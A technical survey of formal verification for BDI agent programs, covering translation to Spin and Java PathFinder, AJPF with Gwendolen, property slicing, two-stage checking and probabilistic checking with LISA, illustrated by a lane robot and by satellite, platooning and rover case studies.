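| Bound | Maximum number of | Value for the lane robot |
|---|---|---|
| MTerm | arguments of a predicate or action | 2 |
| MConj | conditions in a plan's context | 4, for P3 |
| MVar | variables in a plan | 3, for P3 |
| MInst | beliefs with the same predicate | 8, for `location` |
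| MBel | beliefs at one time | 11 |
| MEv | events waiting | depends on the traffic |
| MInt | plan instances in all the intentions together | 5, to take waste from a to d |
| MAct | actions waiting for the environment | 1, if the environment executes each at once |
| MMsg | messages waiting | 1, if the operator sends one at a time |

MInst is 8 rather than 7 because the belief revision code adds new beliefs before deleting old ones, so the robot briefly believes that it is in two lanes. MInt has to be higher than 5 if the operator can send requests while the robot is carrying waste.

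If the agent exceeds a bound, an assertion in the Promela code fails and Spin stops. A bound that is too low therefore interrupts the check and can't make a faulty program pass.

The agent handles one event per cycle, so if cars come and go faster than that, the event queue eventually exceeds any bound, and the user has to limit the traffic in the model. The retry plan for `-!location(robot,X)`, which can make the stack grow, would cause a similar problem with MInt, but the translation described in Bordini and colleagues' 2006 overview doesn't handle plan failure. The model discards an event if no plan is applicable, as under Appl2, even if the developer intends to run the program on Jason.

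AgentSpeak(F) also excludes structured terms, goals posted with unbound variables, and `not` before a predicate with an unbound variable. The lane robot's program satisfies these restrictions, because `adjacent(Y,Z)` binds Z before P3 reaches `not location(car,Z)`. The comparison `not (X = Y)` has to be written with one of the language's predefined operators.

### The reasoning cycle in Promela

Each agent becomes a Promela process. Most of its data go into channels, which are queues of limited length:

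| Part of the agent | Promela code |
|---|---|
| names of predicates, actions and constants | integers, because Promela has no strings |
| belief base, inbox and events | channels `b`, `m` and `e` |
| adopted plans | an array with each plan's variable bindings and a counter for its next formula |
| intentions ready to run | channel `i`, which holds positions in that array |
| plan bodies | procedures that execute one formula per call |
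| percepts and requested actions | channels `p` and `a`, which all agents share with the environment |

The process repeats four steps:

1. It handles the first message in the inbox.
2. It revises its beliefs.
3. It removes the first event from the queue and adopts the first applicable plan in the order of the program text.
4. It executes one formula of the first intention in `i`, then puts that intention at the back of the queue unless it has finished or is waiting for a subgoal.

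Each step is atomic, and Spin explores every order in which the agents can take their steps. This covers agents that run at different speeds.

With these defaults, Spin could find the unsafe trace if a second agent played the operator and the environment let a car enter b. The default order for intentions is round robin, which permits that trace. A developer can replace this order by filling in the procedure `SelectIntention`. To try the earlier repair to S_I, they would add code there that moves the newest entry in `i` to the front.

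The translation supports only tell, untell and achieve messages, so agents cannot receive plans from outside. Agents accept every message they get unless the user changes the trust functions.

The model's reasoning cycle differs slightly from the one in the transition rules. In the model, an event with no relevant plan uses up a cycle, whereas under Rel2 the agent goes on to the next event at once. The robot's trip from a to b takes four cycles in the model and three under the rules, so the robot may meet a deadline stated in cycles in only one of them.

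The user writes the environment by hand as another Promela process, which reads actions from `a` and changes the percepts in `p`. For the lane robot, this process has to move the robot, pick up and drop the waste, and let cars come and go. If it never lets a car enter a lane while the robot is about to move there, Spin will report that R1 holds, but that result will be weak evidence that R1 would hold on a real road.

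As Bordini and colleagues describe the default belief revision, it deletes every belief that is no longer a percept. Taken literally, this would delete the adjacency facts in the first cycle, so the environment should supply them as percepts. The environment might leave a move waiting in `a` while the robot revises its beliefs, which can violate R1 even with the repaired S_I. The user could exclude such runs by making belief revision wait until `a` is empty.

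### The Java version

*Verifiable Multi-agent Programs* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) adds a translation into Java. Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java, explores the compiled program on its own virtual machine. This translation is simpler because Java objects can represent plans and intentions, and unification is easier to write in Java. The user writes the environment as a Java class. In principle, JPF can also check ordinary Java code that the agents use, except for native methods, which are written in another language.

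Java data structures can grow as needed, so most of the nine bounds disappear. The user still has to keep the structures small, because an event queue that grows forever now gives JPF more and more states to explore instead of causing an assertion to fail. JPF is also much slower than Spin, because it executes bytecode, whereas Spin works on an abstract model.

### The cleaning robots

The 2006 overview compares the two translations on an example with two robots. Robot r1 searches a 5 by 5 grid for garbage, carries each piece to r2 at an incinerator in the middle, and returns to where it found the piece. Robot r2 has a single plan, which is to burn whatever arrives. The environment places two pieces of garbage at random, and r1's arm may fail up to twice before it grips a piece.

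Model checking exposed a mistake in r1's program. The plan for picking up garbage originally had an empty context, so r1 also reacted to garbage it passed while delivering another piece. The environment had a mistake too. The action `next(slot)`, which moves r1 to the next square of its search, did not at first skip r2's square, and r1 behaved inconsistently whenever it passed through that square.

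Bordini and colleagues checked six specifications:

| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((Bel r1 garbage(r1)) ⇒ ◇garbage(r2)) | if r1 believes there is garbage where it stands, there will be garbage at r2 |
| 2 | □((pos(r1,2,2) ∧ (Does r1 drop(garb))) ⇒ ◇(Des r1 go(back))) | after dropping garbage at r2, r1 will want to go back |
| 3 | ◇((Int r1 take(garb,r2)) ∧ ◇(Does r1 drop(garb))) | at some point r1 intends to take garbage to r2, and it later drops garbage |
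| 4 | ◇((Int r1 continue(check)) ∧ (Bel r1 checking(slots))) | at some point r1 intends to resume its search and believes it is searching |
| 5 | □((Des r1 continue(check)) ⇒ ◇(Does r1 next(slot))) | if r1 wants to resume its search, it will move to the next square |
| 6 | □((Does r1 next(slot)) ⇒ (¬pos(r1,2,2) ∧ (Bel r1 checking(slots)))) | r1 moves to the next square only while searching, and never from r2's square |

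All the specifications except the first hold. Specification 1 fails even though r1 takes all the garbage it finds to r2. After r1 drops the last piece at the incinerator, it correctly believes that there is garbage where it stands. If r2 burns that piece before r1 revises its beliefs, r1 briefly still believes there is garbage there, but no garbage will ever be at r2 again.

The robots behave correctly in this counterexample. The problem is that the specification relies on a belief that can be out of date, as R1 does for the lane robot. Replacing `(Bel r1 garbage(r1))` with the plain atom `garbage(r1)`, which refers to the environment, would remove this counterexample.

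For specification 4, the two model checkers needed:

| | States | Memory | Time | Time with the garbage at fixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 211 MB | 66 seconds | 5 seconds |
| JPF | 236,946 | 367 MB | 18 hours 49 minutes | 77 seconds |

These times are now of historical interest. Bordini and colleagues used an old version of JPF and expected a specialized one to be at least ten times faster. The last column shows that fixing two positions in the environment made the JPF check almost 900 times faster, but the result then covered only one arrangement of the garbage.

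### Slicing away irrelevant plans

The 320 states counted earlier for the lane robot cover only the road, the robot's position and the waste. The robot's beliefs about cars can be out of date, so including them multiplies the number of states by up to 16, to 5,120. Events, intentions and messages multiply it further.

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, reduce the number by *property-based slicing*, which removes plans that can't affect the property to be checked. Their algorithm has three stages:

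1. It builds a graph of dependencies. Edges run from a plan's trigger and context to the steps of its body, from a posted goal to the plans for it, from an action to the percepts it changes, and from percepts to the plans they trigger.
2. It marks every plan from which a path leads to something the property mentions. For `(Does robot move(a,b))`, it marks the plans that can lead to that move.
3. It deletes the unmarked plans.

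In *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher report that the original method cut the time to check one property by 61%.

The reduction from slicing depends on the property and the environment. If percepts can change spontaneously, as when a car arrives, the algorithm adds an edge from every action to those changes. R1 includes a belief about a car, so the slicer keeps every plan that contains an action.

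It can also delete too much. The graph shows which plans can trigger others or change their data, but not which plans make others wait. Suppose the lane robot has another plan, which makes two notes whenever the robot enters a lane:

```
(V)  +location(robot,X) : true
         <- +visited(X);
            +last(X).
```

V contains no actions and no other plan uses its notes, so the slicer deletes it. Now suppose there is no waste on the road, the operator asks the robot to go from a to c, and the environment carries out each move at once. Without V, the robot has only one intention, and P3 always moves in the cycle in which the agent checks its context. With V, the Promela model can run like this:

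| Cycle | New belief | Event handled | Formula executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | the goal to be in c; the agent adopts P3 | `move(a,b)` |
| 2 | the robot is in b | the robot's arrival in b; the agent adopts V | P3 posts its goal again |
| 3 | | the robot's departure from a; no plan | `+visited(b)` |
| 4 | | the goal to be in c; lane c is clear, so the agent adopts P3 | `+last(b)` |
| 5 | a car is in c | the note about b; no plan | `move(b,c)` |

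The robot violates R1 for lane c in cycle 5. The sliced program satisfies R1, so Spin would miss the violation. A developer who slices a program to check a property that depends on timing should keep every plan that can compete for a cycle, or first repair S_I so that such plans can't delay a move.

Winikoff and colleagues describe a finer method for Gwendolen, another BDI language. Their method accounts for the order of steps in a plan, the order of the plans and the agent's initial goals, all of which the original graph ignores. It removes code that the agent can never reach and can shorten a plan without deleting all of it. They report a substantial gain in efficiency but leave a formal proof of correctness to future work.

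They also model the environment differently from the original method, which links each action to its effects. They list the beliefs that may change and let any of them change at any time. This suits the lane robot, since a car may arrive at any moment and a move may take effect late or not at all.

### Generating the model with the agent's own interpreter

Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, criticize the AgentSpeak(F) approach because it is slow, hard to understand and checks only an abstract version of the system. Their language, vGOAL, extends GOAL. Their translator uses vGOAL's own decision-making code to work out what the agents can do in each state, instead of a second interpreter written for the model checker. It starts from the initial state and continues until it finds no new states. It then writes out the list of states and transitions for the model checker NuSMV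 or, with probabilities, for Storm.

Yang and Holvoet prove that their algorithm generates a model equivalent to the vGOAL specification, but their proof does not cover the code that implements the algorithm.

The test case for the method is a warehouse where three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. Actions can fail, and the robots need permission to enter a location, which prevents collisions. The safety requirements concern battery levels and locations.

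| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to generate the model | Time to check it with NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 90 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 24 minutes |

Generating the model takes most of the time, so a faster model checker would help little.

NuSMV checks formulas of computation tree logic (CTL), which can require something of every path from a state or of at least one. Yang and Holvoet want to verify that the robots can complete their deliveries without any error, and write this as

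EG(non-errors → EF liveness)

Here EG means "on some path, always", EF means "on some path, eventually", and "liveness" stands for having achieved all the goals. The formula is too weak. Suppose a system has only one path, which leads from the initial state through an error to the goals. The formula holds, because the goals are reachable from the initial state and it requires nothing of the error state itself. The intended property is

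E[non-errors U (non-errors ∧ liveness)]

which requires one path that stays free of errors until the robots achieve their goals.

For larger systems, Yang and Holvoet propose a quick search for errors. It first checks each robot alone with all its different goals, then all the robots together with one goal each, in every combination. For the larger warehouse example, the search used 11 small models with 24,355 states in total and took 25 minutes. An error in any of these models shows that the full specification is unsound, but finding no errors doesn't show that it is sound. In the small models with three robots, each robot makes a single delivery from its starting position, so the search can miss a conflict that arises only when one robot has begun its second delivery while another is still on its first.

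## Model checking the program that will run

Bordini and colleagues used Spin and JPF to check a translated copy of the agent. The copy's reasoning cycle can differ from that of the interpreter that runs the original. Each translator also handles only one agent language, so supporting another means working out again how to encode beliefs, plans and intentions for the model checker.

In *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues (2008) proposed checking the program and its interpreter together. The developer runs the agent on an interpreter written in Java, and the model checker executes that same interpreter, with the program loaded, along every path it could take. The result applies to the deployed agent as long as it runs on that interpreter.

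### The Agent Infrastructure Layer and Gwendolen

The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a library of Java classes for building such interpreters. It supplies belief bases, plan libraries, intentions and ready-made transition rules, which the interpreter's author arranges into the language's reasoning cycle. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) reports that an interpreter for the small BDI language SAAPL took about a week to write and debug, and one for GOAL took about two weeks.

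An AIL intention is a table with one row for each step that the agent still has to execute. With P3 adopted for the goal of being in b, the lane robot's intention would be:

| Event | Step | Guard | Bindings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+!location(robot,b)` | `move(Y,Z)` | P3's context | X = b, Y = a, Z = b |
| `+!location(robot,b)` | `!location(robot,X)` | true | X = b, Y = a, Z = b |

The guard is a condition that must hold before the agent executes the step. In *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues gave every row its own guard because some languages, such as Jadex, can check a condition before every step of a plan. AgentSpeak checks a plan's context only when the agent adopts the plan, so AIL attaches the context to the first row alone.

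In the cycle they describe, the agent selects an intention, finds a plan for it if it needs one, executes the top step, and only then takes in percepts and messages. The agent therefore checks P3's context and issues the move in the same cycle, so the unsafe trace can't occur. The earlier repair to S_I had to produce this effect by hand. A proof for a robot running on this cycle therefore wouldn't carry over to Jason, where the trace is possible.

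Dennis and colleagues developed the language Gwendolen while designing AIL, and most of the case studies below use it. In Gwendolen, P3 could be written like this:

```
+!location(robot,X) [achieve] :
      {B location(robot,Y), B adjacent(Y,Z), ~B location(car,Z)}
   <- move(Y,Z);
```

`B` tests for a belief and `~B` for its absence. The label `achieve` makes the agent keep trying plans for the goal until it believes the goal is achieved, so the plan doesn't need to post the goal again and P2 is unnecessary. A plan can also contain a step such as `*clear(Z)`, which suspends the intention until the agent believes `clear(Z)`.

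### How AJPF evaluates a property

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends JPF with properties about agents. Its controller repeatedly chooses an agent that is not asleep and lets it run. As *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes, the search branches at each of these choices, follows one branch to its end, and then backtracks to try the others. It also branches wherever the environment makes a random choice.

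Formulas combine the temporal operators, except "next", with five operators for agents and their environment:

| Operator | True if |
|---|---|
| B_ag f | f follows from the beliefs of agent ag |
| G_ag f | f is one of ag's goals |
| I_ag f | f is one of ag's goals and ag has selected a plan for it |
| A_ag f | the last action that changed the environment was f, by ag |
| P(f) | f holds in the environment, whether or not an agent has perceived it |

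As in Bordini and colleagues' language, B, G and I can't contain temporal operators or each other. AJPF evaluates a formula as follows:

1. It lists the formula's atomic statements, such as B_robot `location(car,b)`, and creates a Java object for each.
2. Each time an agent completes a reasoning cycle, these objects look up the answers in the agent's data and store "true" or "false". An interpreter's author can choose to do this after every transition rule instead.
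3. When JPF registers a new state, AJPF copies the stored values into a graph of numbered states.
4. AJPF searches the graph together with an automaton that recognizes violations of the formula.

Checking only after complete cycles keeps the graph small. It also removes the gaps in which the lane robot seemed to lose its desire while an event was in T. However, it can miss a condition that becomes true and then false again within one cycle.

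The operator A refers to the last action, whereas `Does` referred to the next one. If a developer replaced `Does` with A in R1, the formula would be violated when a car entered b after the robot had safely arrived, because `move(a,b)` would still be the last action. For R3, the environment can set a flag whenever it carries out a move into an occupied lane, and the developer can check □¬P(`entered_occupied_lane`). This works even with faulty sensors if the environment sets the flag from the cars' true positions.

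### Can AJPF check a Jason program?

In 2011, Dennis and colleagues reported AIL interpreters for Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL, and verified a system that combined agents written in each of the three languages. Their paper lists no interpreter for AgentSpeak or Jason, although the earlier paper on AIL's semantics had described plans for an AgentSpeak compiler.

Jason's interpreter is written in Java, so JPF could in principle execute it, and AJPF has an interface through which an interpreter not built on AIL can report beliefs, goals and actions. Someone would have to connect Jason to this interface and then keep the search manageable. For example, if an interpreter stores a counter that rises in every cycle, JPF treats each state as new, even when only the counter has changed. AIL marks such data so that JPF ignores it.

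A Jason developer can instead rewrite the agent in Gwendolen and deploy that version, or build an AIL interpreter that follows Jason's rules. Dennis and colleagues had not proved that their interpreters follow the published semantics of each language. AJPF checks what the interpreter does, so the missing proof undermines the result only for agents that run on a different interpreter.

### Verifying the agent's decisions alone

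AJPF still needs an environment, and no Java program can reproduce a real road. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling the world by verifying only the part of the system that decides. They split an autonomous system into a controller, which handles continuous quantities such as speed, and a BDI agent, which chooses what to do. An abstraction layer between them turns sensor readings into beliefs, such as "safe to change lane". They then proceed in five steps:

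1. List every belief and message that can reach the agent from outside, using the code of the abstraction layer and of the other agents.
2. Replace everything outside the agent with an environment that supplies these inputs in arbitrary combinations.
3. Use AJPF to prove a property of the agent's beliefs, goals and actions.
4. State any assumptions about the outside world as formulas, and derive stronger properties from them.
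5. If there are several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by logical proof.

The property to prove is now that the agent never chooses something it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. If this holds for every combination of inputs, it holds for the ones that real sensors produce. For the lane robot, the method could establish R1 but not R3. It doesn't show that the robot's beliefs are true, that its wheels move as commanded or that it moves in time. Checking those requires sensor tests, control theory and models with time or probabilities.

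The inputs are also not fully arbitrary in Dennis and colleagues' satellite study, which treats reasoning as instantaneous and so lets the inputs change only when the agent takes an action. Under the same simplification, AJPF would miss the lane robot's unsafe trace even on an interpreter that permits it, because the car arrives while the robot is reasoning rather than acting. AJPF can find that trace only if the environment can change the percepts in every cycle.

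### False alarms and added assumptions

Arbitrary inputs include impossible ones. Suppose the lane robot has eight possible percepts, one for its own presence in each lane and one for a car in each lane. Of the 256 combinations, only 64 place the robot in exactly one lane. In the others, it may believe that it is in both lanes a and c, or in no lane, and AJPF can report a violation that could never happen on the road.

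A developer can remove these false alarms by restricting the environment's code, which makes the search smaller but hides the restriction from anyone who reads only the result. Or they can leave the environment unchanged and check a formula of the form "assumption ⇒ property", which makes the assumption visible, but the longer formula makes the search larger. Dennis and colleagues prefer to state assumptions openly, though they also limit the inputs when the search gets too large.

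Their simplest example is a robot that searches a 3 by 3 grid for someone buried in rubble. They use AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that it really finds the person, they also assume that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. An automatic theorem prover then completes the proof. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already left.

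They also verify that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The formula tests for the belief `can_leave`, whereas the printed part of the program adds the belief `leave`. Such mismatches are dangerous in a safety property because a formula of the form "if the agent believes X, then Y" is true of any agent that never believes X.

A second robot lifts the rubble. Dennis and colleagues check separately that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone and that the lifter frees the person when it receives the message. Assuming that messages arrive, these two results imply that the lifter eventually believes the person is free, so AJPF never has to search the states of both robots together.

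Inputs that seem impossible can be worth keeping when model checking an agent. In a study of cruise control, the agent could receive reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor might send.

### Satellites and cruise control

The code in the satellite study was not written for verification, and its developers had already tested it in simulation and on hardware. Each satellite has to take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster fails. AJPF found cases that the tests had missed, such as a report of a newly broken thruster after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, and the developers added plans to handle them.

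These are some of the properties that Dennis and colleagues verified, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Agent and inputs | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellite, no thruster failures | if planning and plan execution succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | if planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
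| satellite, only thruster x may fail | if planning, plan execution and repairs succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| leader of four satellites | if all of them respond, it eventually believes they are in a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| leader, changing formation | if all of them respond, then whenever it believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

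The third property covers only one thruster because the assumptions for all three made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. The property also relies on the assumption that a broken thruster never leads the agent to believe it has aborted. The agent reaches that belief by its own reasoning, not as an input from the environment. If the agent aborted too readily, the assumption would exclude the runs in which it did so. Assumptions should therefore cover only inputs from outside the agent.

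One of the leader's safety properties is meant to rule out assigning a satellite to two positions at once, but the printed formula is weaker than this description. It only requires that a satellite assigned to the left is not also assigned to both the middle and the right, so a satellite assigned to just the left and the middle satisfies it. The formula should join the middle and right assignments with "or" instead of "and".

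The cruise-control study connects AJPF with a proof about physical motion. Loos and others had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to prove that cars following certain rules don't collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also pursues goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and follows the UK Highway Code's rules for overtaking. They verified

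□(A_car `accelerate` → B_car `safe`)

and similar properties for changing lanes. The agent's extra goals therefore don't make it break the rules on which the proof of safety depends.

AJPF takes the belief `safe` as given. Dennis and colleagues print this condition for it:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here x and v are the positions and speeds of the follower (f) and the leader (l), A is the maximum acceleration, b and B are the minimum and maximum braking, and ε is the reaction time. The condition should guarantee that the follower can still stop in time after accelerating for ε seconds. But it omits the distance the follower covers at its current speed in that time, so the last bracket should be (Aε²/2 + εv_f). With v_f = 30 m/s, ε = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the missing term is 21 metres. AJPF would verify the agent with either condition, so it would not detect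 the omission.

### Vehicle platooning

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to vehicles that follow a human-driven lead vehicle in a convoy. A vehicle requests the leader's permission to join. If it is joining in the middle, the leader first has another vehicle open a gap. Once the joining vehicle receives an agreement, its driver changes lane. Its agent then switches on automatic speed control, followed by automatic steering when the vehicle is close enough to the one ahead.

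Kamali and colleagues checked the Gwendolen code that controls the vehicles in their simulator and was intended to control real ones. The main property is that a vehicle with the goal of joining doesn't start to change lane unless it believes it has received the leader's agreement. They also give a simpler version, in which a vehicle never changes lane if it never believes it has an agreement. The simpler version would allow a vehicle to change lane first and receive the agreement later, so only the version with "unless" expresses the requirement.

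AJPF took about 12 hours to verify the agent and could not handle a whole platoon. To check a platoon, Kamali and colleagues built a simplified model by hand for Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. Uppaal checked the properties for a leader and three followers in less than 3 seconds. One property is that the gap is already open when a vehicle has received an agreement. AJPF had shown that the vehicle waits for the agreement, so together the results show that it waits for the gap.

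Kamali and colleagues prove that the results can be combined in this way. Their proof requires that each property about beliefs concern only one agent, that no formula mix beliefs with time limits, and that the agent's reasoning take no time. It also requires the Uppaal model of each agent to have the same inputs and outputs as the real code. To support this last requirement, they extracted formulas from the Uppaal model and checked them against the code with AJPF, which is weaker than proving that the two behave alike.

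The time limits in the Uppaal model need checking too. Kamali and colleagues give 20 ± 5 seconds for changing lane and 10 ± 5 seconds each for setting a gap and for closing up. They describe joining as setting a gap, changing lane, closing up and setting a gap again, which totals 30 to 70 seconds, but the property they report verifying gives 50 to 90. The durations for leaving total 20 to 40 seconds, but the property gives 30 to 50. Both properties would fit if each task took five seconds longer than stated.

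The most serious limitation is that Kamali and colleagues didn't implement the procedures for keeping a platoon safe when communication is delayed, or for dissolving it when the delay is too great to recover from. With those procedures included, AJPF could not verify any property. A follow-up paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), added reasoning about space. Before changing lanes, a vehicle claims room in the new lane, and it turns the claim into a reservation only if it decides that the change is safe.

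### Two-stage verification

AJPF is slow mainly because it has to execute a Java interpreter to find each new state. Yang and Holvoet cite a property that took 9 hours to check in AJPF and 65 seconds in Spin. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, therefore use AJPF only to generate the graph of states, then export it to a faster model checker. Each exported state is a number with a list of statements marked true or false, so the second model checker doesn't have to handle plans or intentions. AJPF can export to Spin, and to PRISM for models with probabilities.

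They tested the export to Spin on a satellite leader that never believes something bad has happened, adding one assumption at a time:

| Assumptions | AJPF alone | AJPF generates the graph | Spin checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
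| 5 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

The export saves almost no time for a single property, but it helps when a developer has several to check, because one graph can serve them all. The graph for the last row contains every statement that the other rows need. If Spin's times stayed about the same on that graph, a developer could check all six formulas in about 23 minutes, whereas AJPF alone needs 80 minutes for the first five. The export also made the last check possible, since AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the automaton for that formula.

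The graph records only the statements the developer listed beforehand, so checking a property about any other belief requires a new graph. AJPF also has to generate the whole graph, whereas when it checks "eventually φ" itself, it can abandon each path as soon as φ occurs. For certification, both tools would need approval, perhaps separately and in combination.

### Robots for inspection and hazardous places

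Later robotics projects use AJPF as one tool among several. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) uses AJPF to check a Gwendolen agent for a Mars rover. One property it checks is that whenever the rover sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there. Other tools verify the agent's interface with its environment and the components that carry out its actions, and monitors check the assumptions while the rover runs.

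*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) starts from general requirements about every waypoint an inspection robot might visit. As with the lanes in R1, a requirement about all waypoints becomes a separate property for each one. A scenario with twelve waypoints therefore has twelve such properties, and the result does not cover a route with a thirteenth waypoint.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose using Gwendolen and AJPF for a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. All the system's information goes through a BDI agent and a component that explains the agent's decisions. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, and the system would try out the instruction in the agent's reasoning without moving the rover, then report which condition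 ruled it out. This tests one situation, whereas AJPF would check the same rule in every situation the agent's environment can produce. Luckcuck and colleagues present a design and a worked example, but had not yet built the system or verified an agent for it.

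## Checking probabilities and deadlines

AJPF reports either that a property holds on every run or that some run violates it. When actions fail at random, a developer also needs to know how likely the property is to hold. Suppose the lane robot's gripper fails in one attempt out of ten and the robot tries up to three times. The property "the robot eventually holds the waste" is false because all three attempts can fail, yet the robot succeeds 99.9% of the time. AJPF would give the same verdict if the gripper failed nine times out of ten, although the robot would then succeed only about 27% of the time.

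A robot may correctly decide to get out of a car's way but decide too late. A proof that it leaves within two cycles does not guarantee that it leaves within a given number of seconds unless each cycle also has a time limit.

### The probability of an unsafe move

In the unsafe trace, another intention delayed the move into lane b until a car had arrived. How often this happens depends on two numbers:

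- q, the probability that S_I picks another intention in a given cycle while the move is waiting;
- c, the probability that a car enters b between one cycle and the next.

Assume that these events are independent, that the robot sees every car at once, and that a car stays once it has arrived. The process is then a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one:

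| Current state | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|
| move waiting, lane clear | safe move: 1 − q; still waiting, lane clear: q(1 − c); still waiting, car in lane: qc |
| move waiting, car in lane | unsafe move: 1 − q; still waiting: q |

Counting from the cycle in which the agent adopts P3, the robot moves in cycle k with probability q^(k−1)(1 − q). By then a car has had k − 1 chances to arrive. The probability of an unsafe move within n cycles is therefore

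```
U(n) = sum over k = 1..n of  q^(k-1) (1-q) [1 - (1-c)^(k-1)]

     = 1 - q^n - (1-q) [1 - (q(1-c))^n] / [1 - q(1-c)]
```

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.02, this gives:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(n) | 0 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.94% | 1.96% |

The last value is qc / (1 − q(1 − c)), or 1 in 51. Over 50 such moves, the chance of at least one unsafe move is 63%.

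The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Heavy traffic brings more cars and more events that keep the agent busy. Suppose half the moves happen in quiet traffic, with q = 0.2 and c = 0.01, and half in heavy traffic, with q = 0.8 and c = 0.03. The averages are the same as before, but the chance that a move is unsafe rises from 2.0% to 5.5%.

A developer who doesn't know how S_I will choose can't give q a value. A *Markov decision process* leaves such choices open, and a model checker computes the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of making them. For the lane robot, the lowest probability is 0, when S_I always selects the move immediately. The highest within ten cycles is 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6%, when S_I delays the move until a car arrives.

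The earlier repair to S_I makes q zero, so U(n) is zero too. But the robot can still hit a car its sensors haven't detected. If b is occupied at one check in ten and the sensors miss one car in a hundred, about one move in 900 is unsafe.

### LISA

Working out the chain by hand is practical only for a fragment like this. Izzo, Qu and Veres proposed the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016). LISA is a simplified relative of Jason designed to be easy to turn into a Markov chain. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2018), they developed the design further and generated the model automatically.

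A Jason agent handles one event and executes one step per cycle. A LISA agent handles every event and then executes the next action of every intention, so it doesn't need the event selection function S_E or the intention selection function S_I, and only has to choose between applicable plans. LISA also treats goals as beliefs and never runs two copies of a plan at once, so one number per plan is enough to record its progress.

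The lane robot's stale context could not arise, just as it could not under the multi-action strategy. But P3 would need rewriting, because it posts its own goal again while it is still running, and LISA would not start a second copy.

Each state of the model consists of the current beliefs, the current events and the agent's position in each plan. For each percept and each report from an action, the programmer supplies a probability, an average delay in cycles and a variance. In the case study below, a vehicle that asks its operators what to do in rough seas gets the answer "continue" with probability 0.6 and "abort" with probability 0.4, each after five cycles.

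Izzo and colleagues prove that the agent is a Markov chain if no two plans have the same triggering condition (the event together with the context), and a Markov decision process otherwise. The condition for a Markov chain is too weak as stated. P3 and the unguarded P5 have different contexts, but both are applicable when the next lane is clear, so the agent still has to choose between them. The proof needs the stronger condition that two plans for the same event can never be applicable together.

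The translator writes the model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, with one variable for each belief and one for each plan. A developer can then ask, for example,

P_max=? [F (plan_2 = 1 & plan_4 = 2)]

which is the highest probability that the agent ever reaches action 1 of plan 2 and action 2 of plan 4 at the same time. If those actions are "go left" and "go right", the answer should be 0. LISA agents particularly need this check because they advance all their intentions at once.

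The case study is a surface vehicle that searches for mines. If it misses part of an area, it can go back immediately or at the end of the mission. Izzo and colleagues wrote two versions, each with ten plans, and asked for the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps:

| Version | States | Time to build the model | Time to answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.05 s | 0.6389 |
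| Markov decision process | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.90 s | 0.6357 |

In the second version, the vehicle completes the mission in time with a probability of at least 0.6357, whichever plans it chooses. Izzo and colleagues don't report the maximum, so the result doesn't show how much the choice matters. They write that the time to answer is consistent with the larger number of states, but the larger model took slightly less time. The limit of 100 steps may cover only 50 reasoning cycles, because the PRISM model updates beliefs in one step and plans in the next.

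Building the model takes most of the time, and the agent can do it before the mission. During operation, the agent can query the model from its current state, either to turn the answers to fixed questions into beliefs, which may trigger plans, or to choose the applicable plan most likely to succeed. Izzo and colleagues call this run-time verification, although it predicts what may happen instead of monitoring for violations. A two-second answer may be fast enough for a ship planning its search but too slow for a robot with a car approaching.

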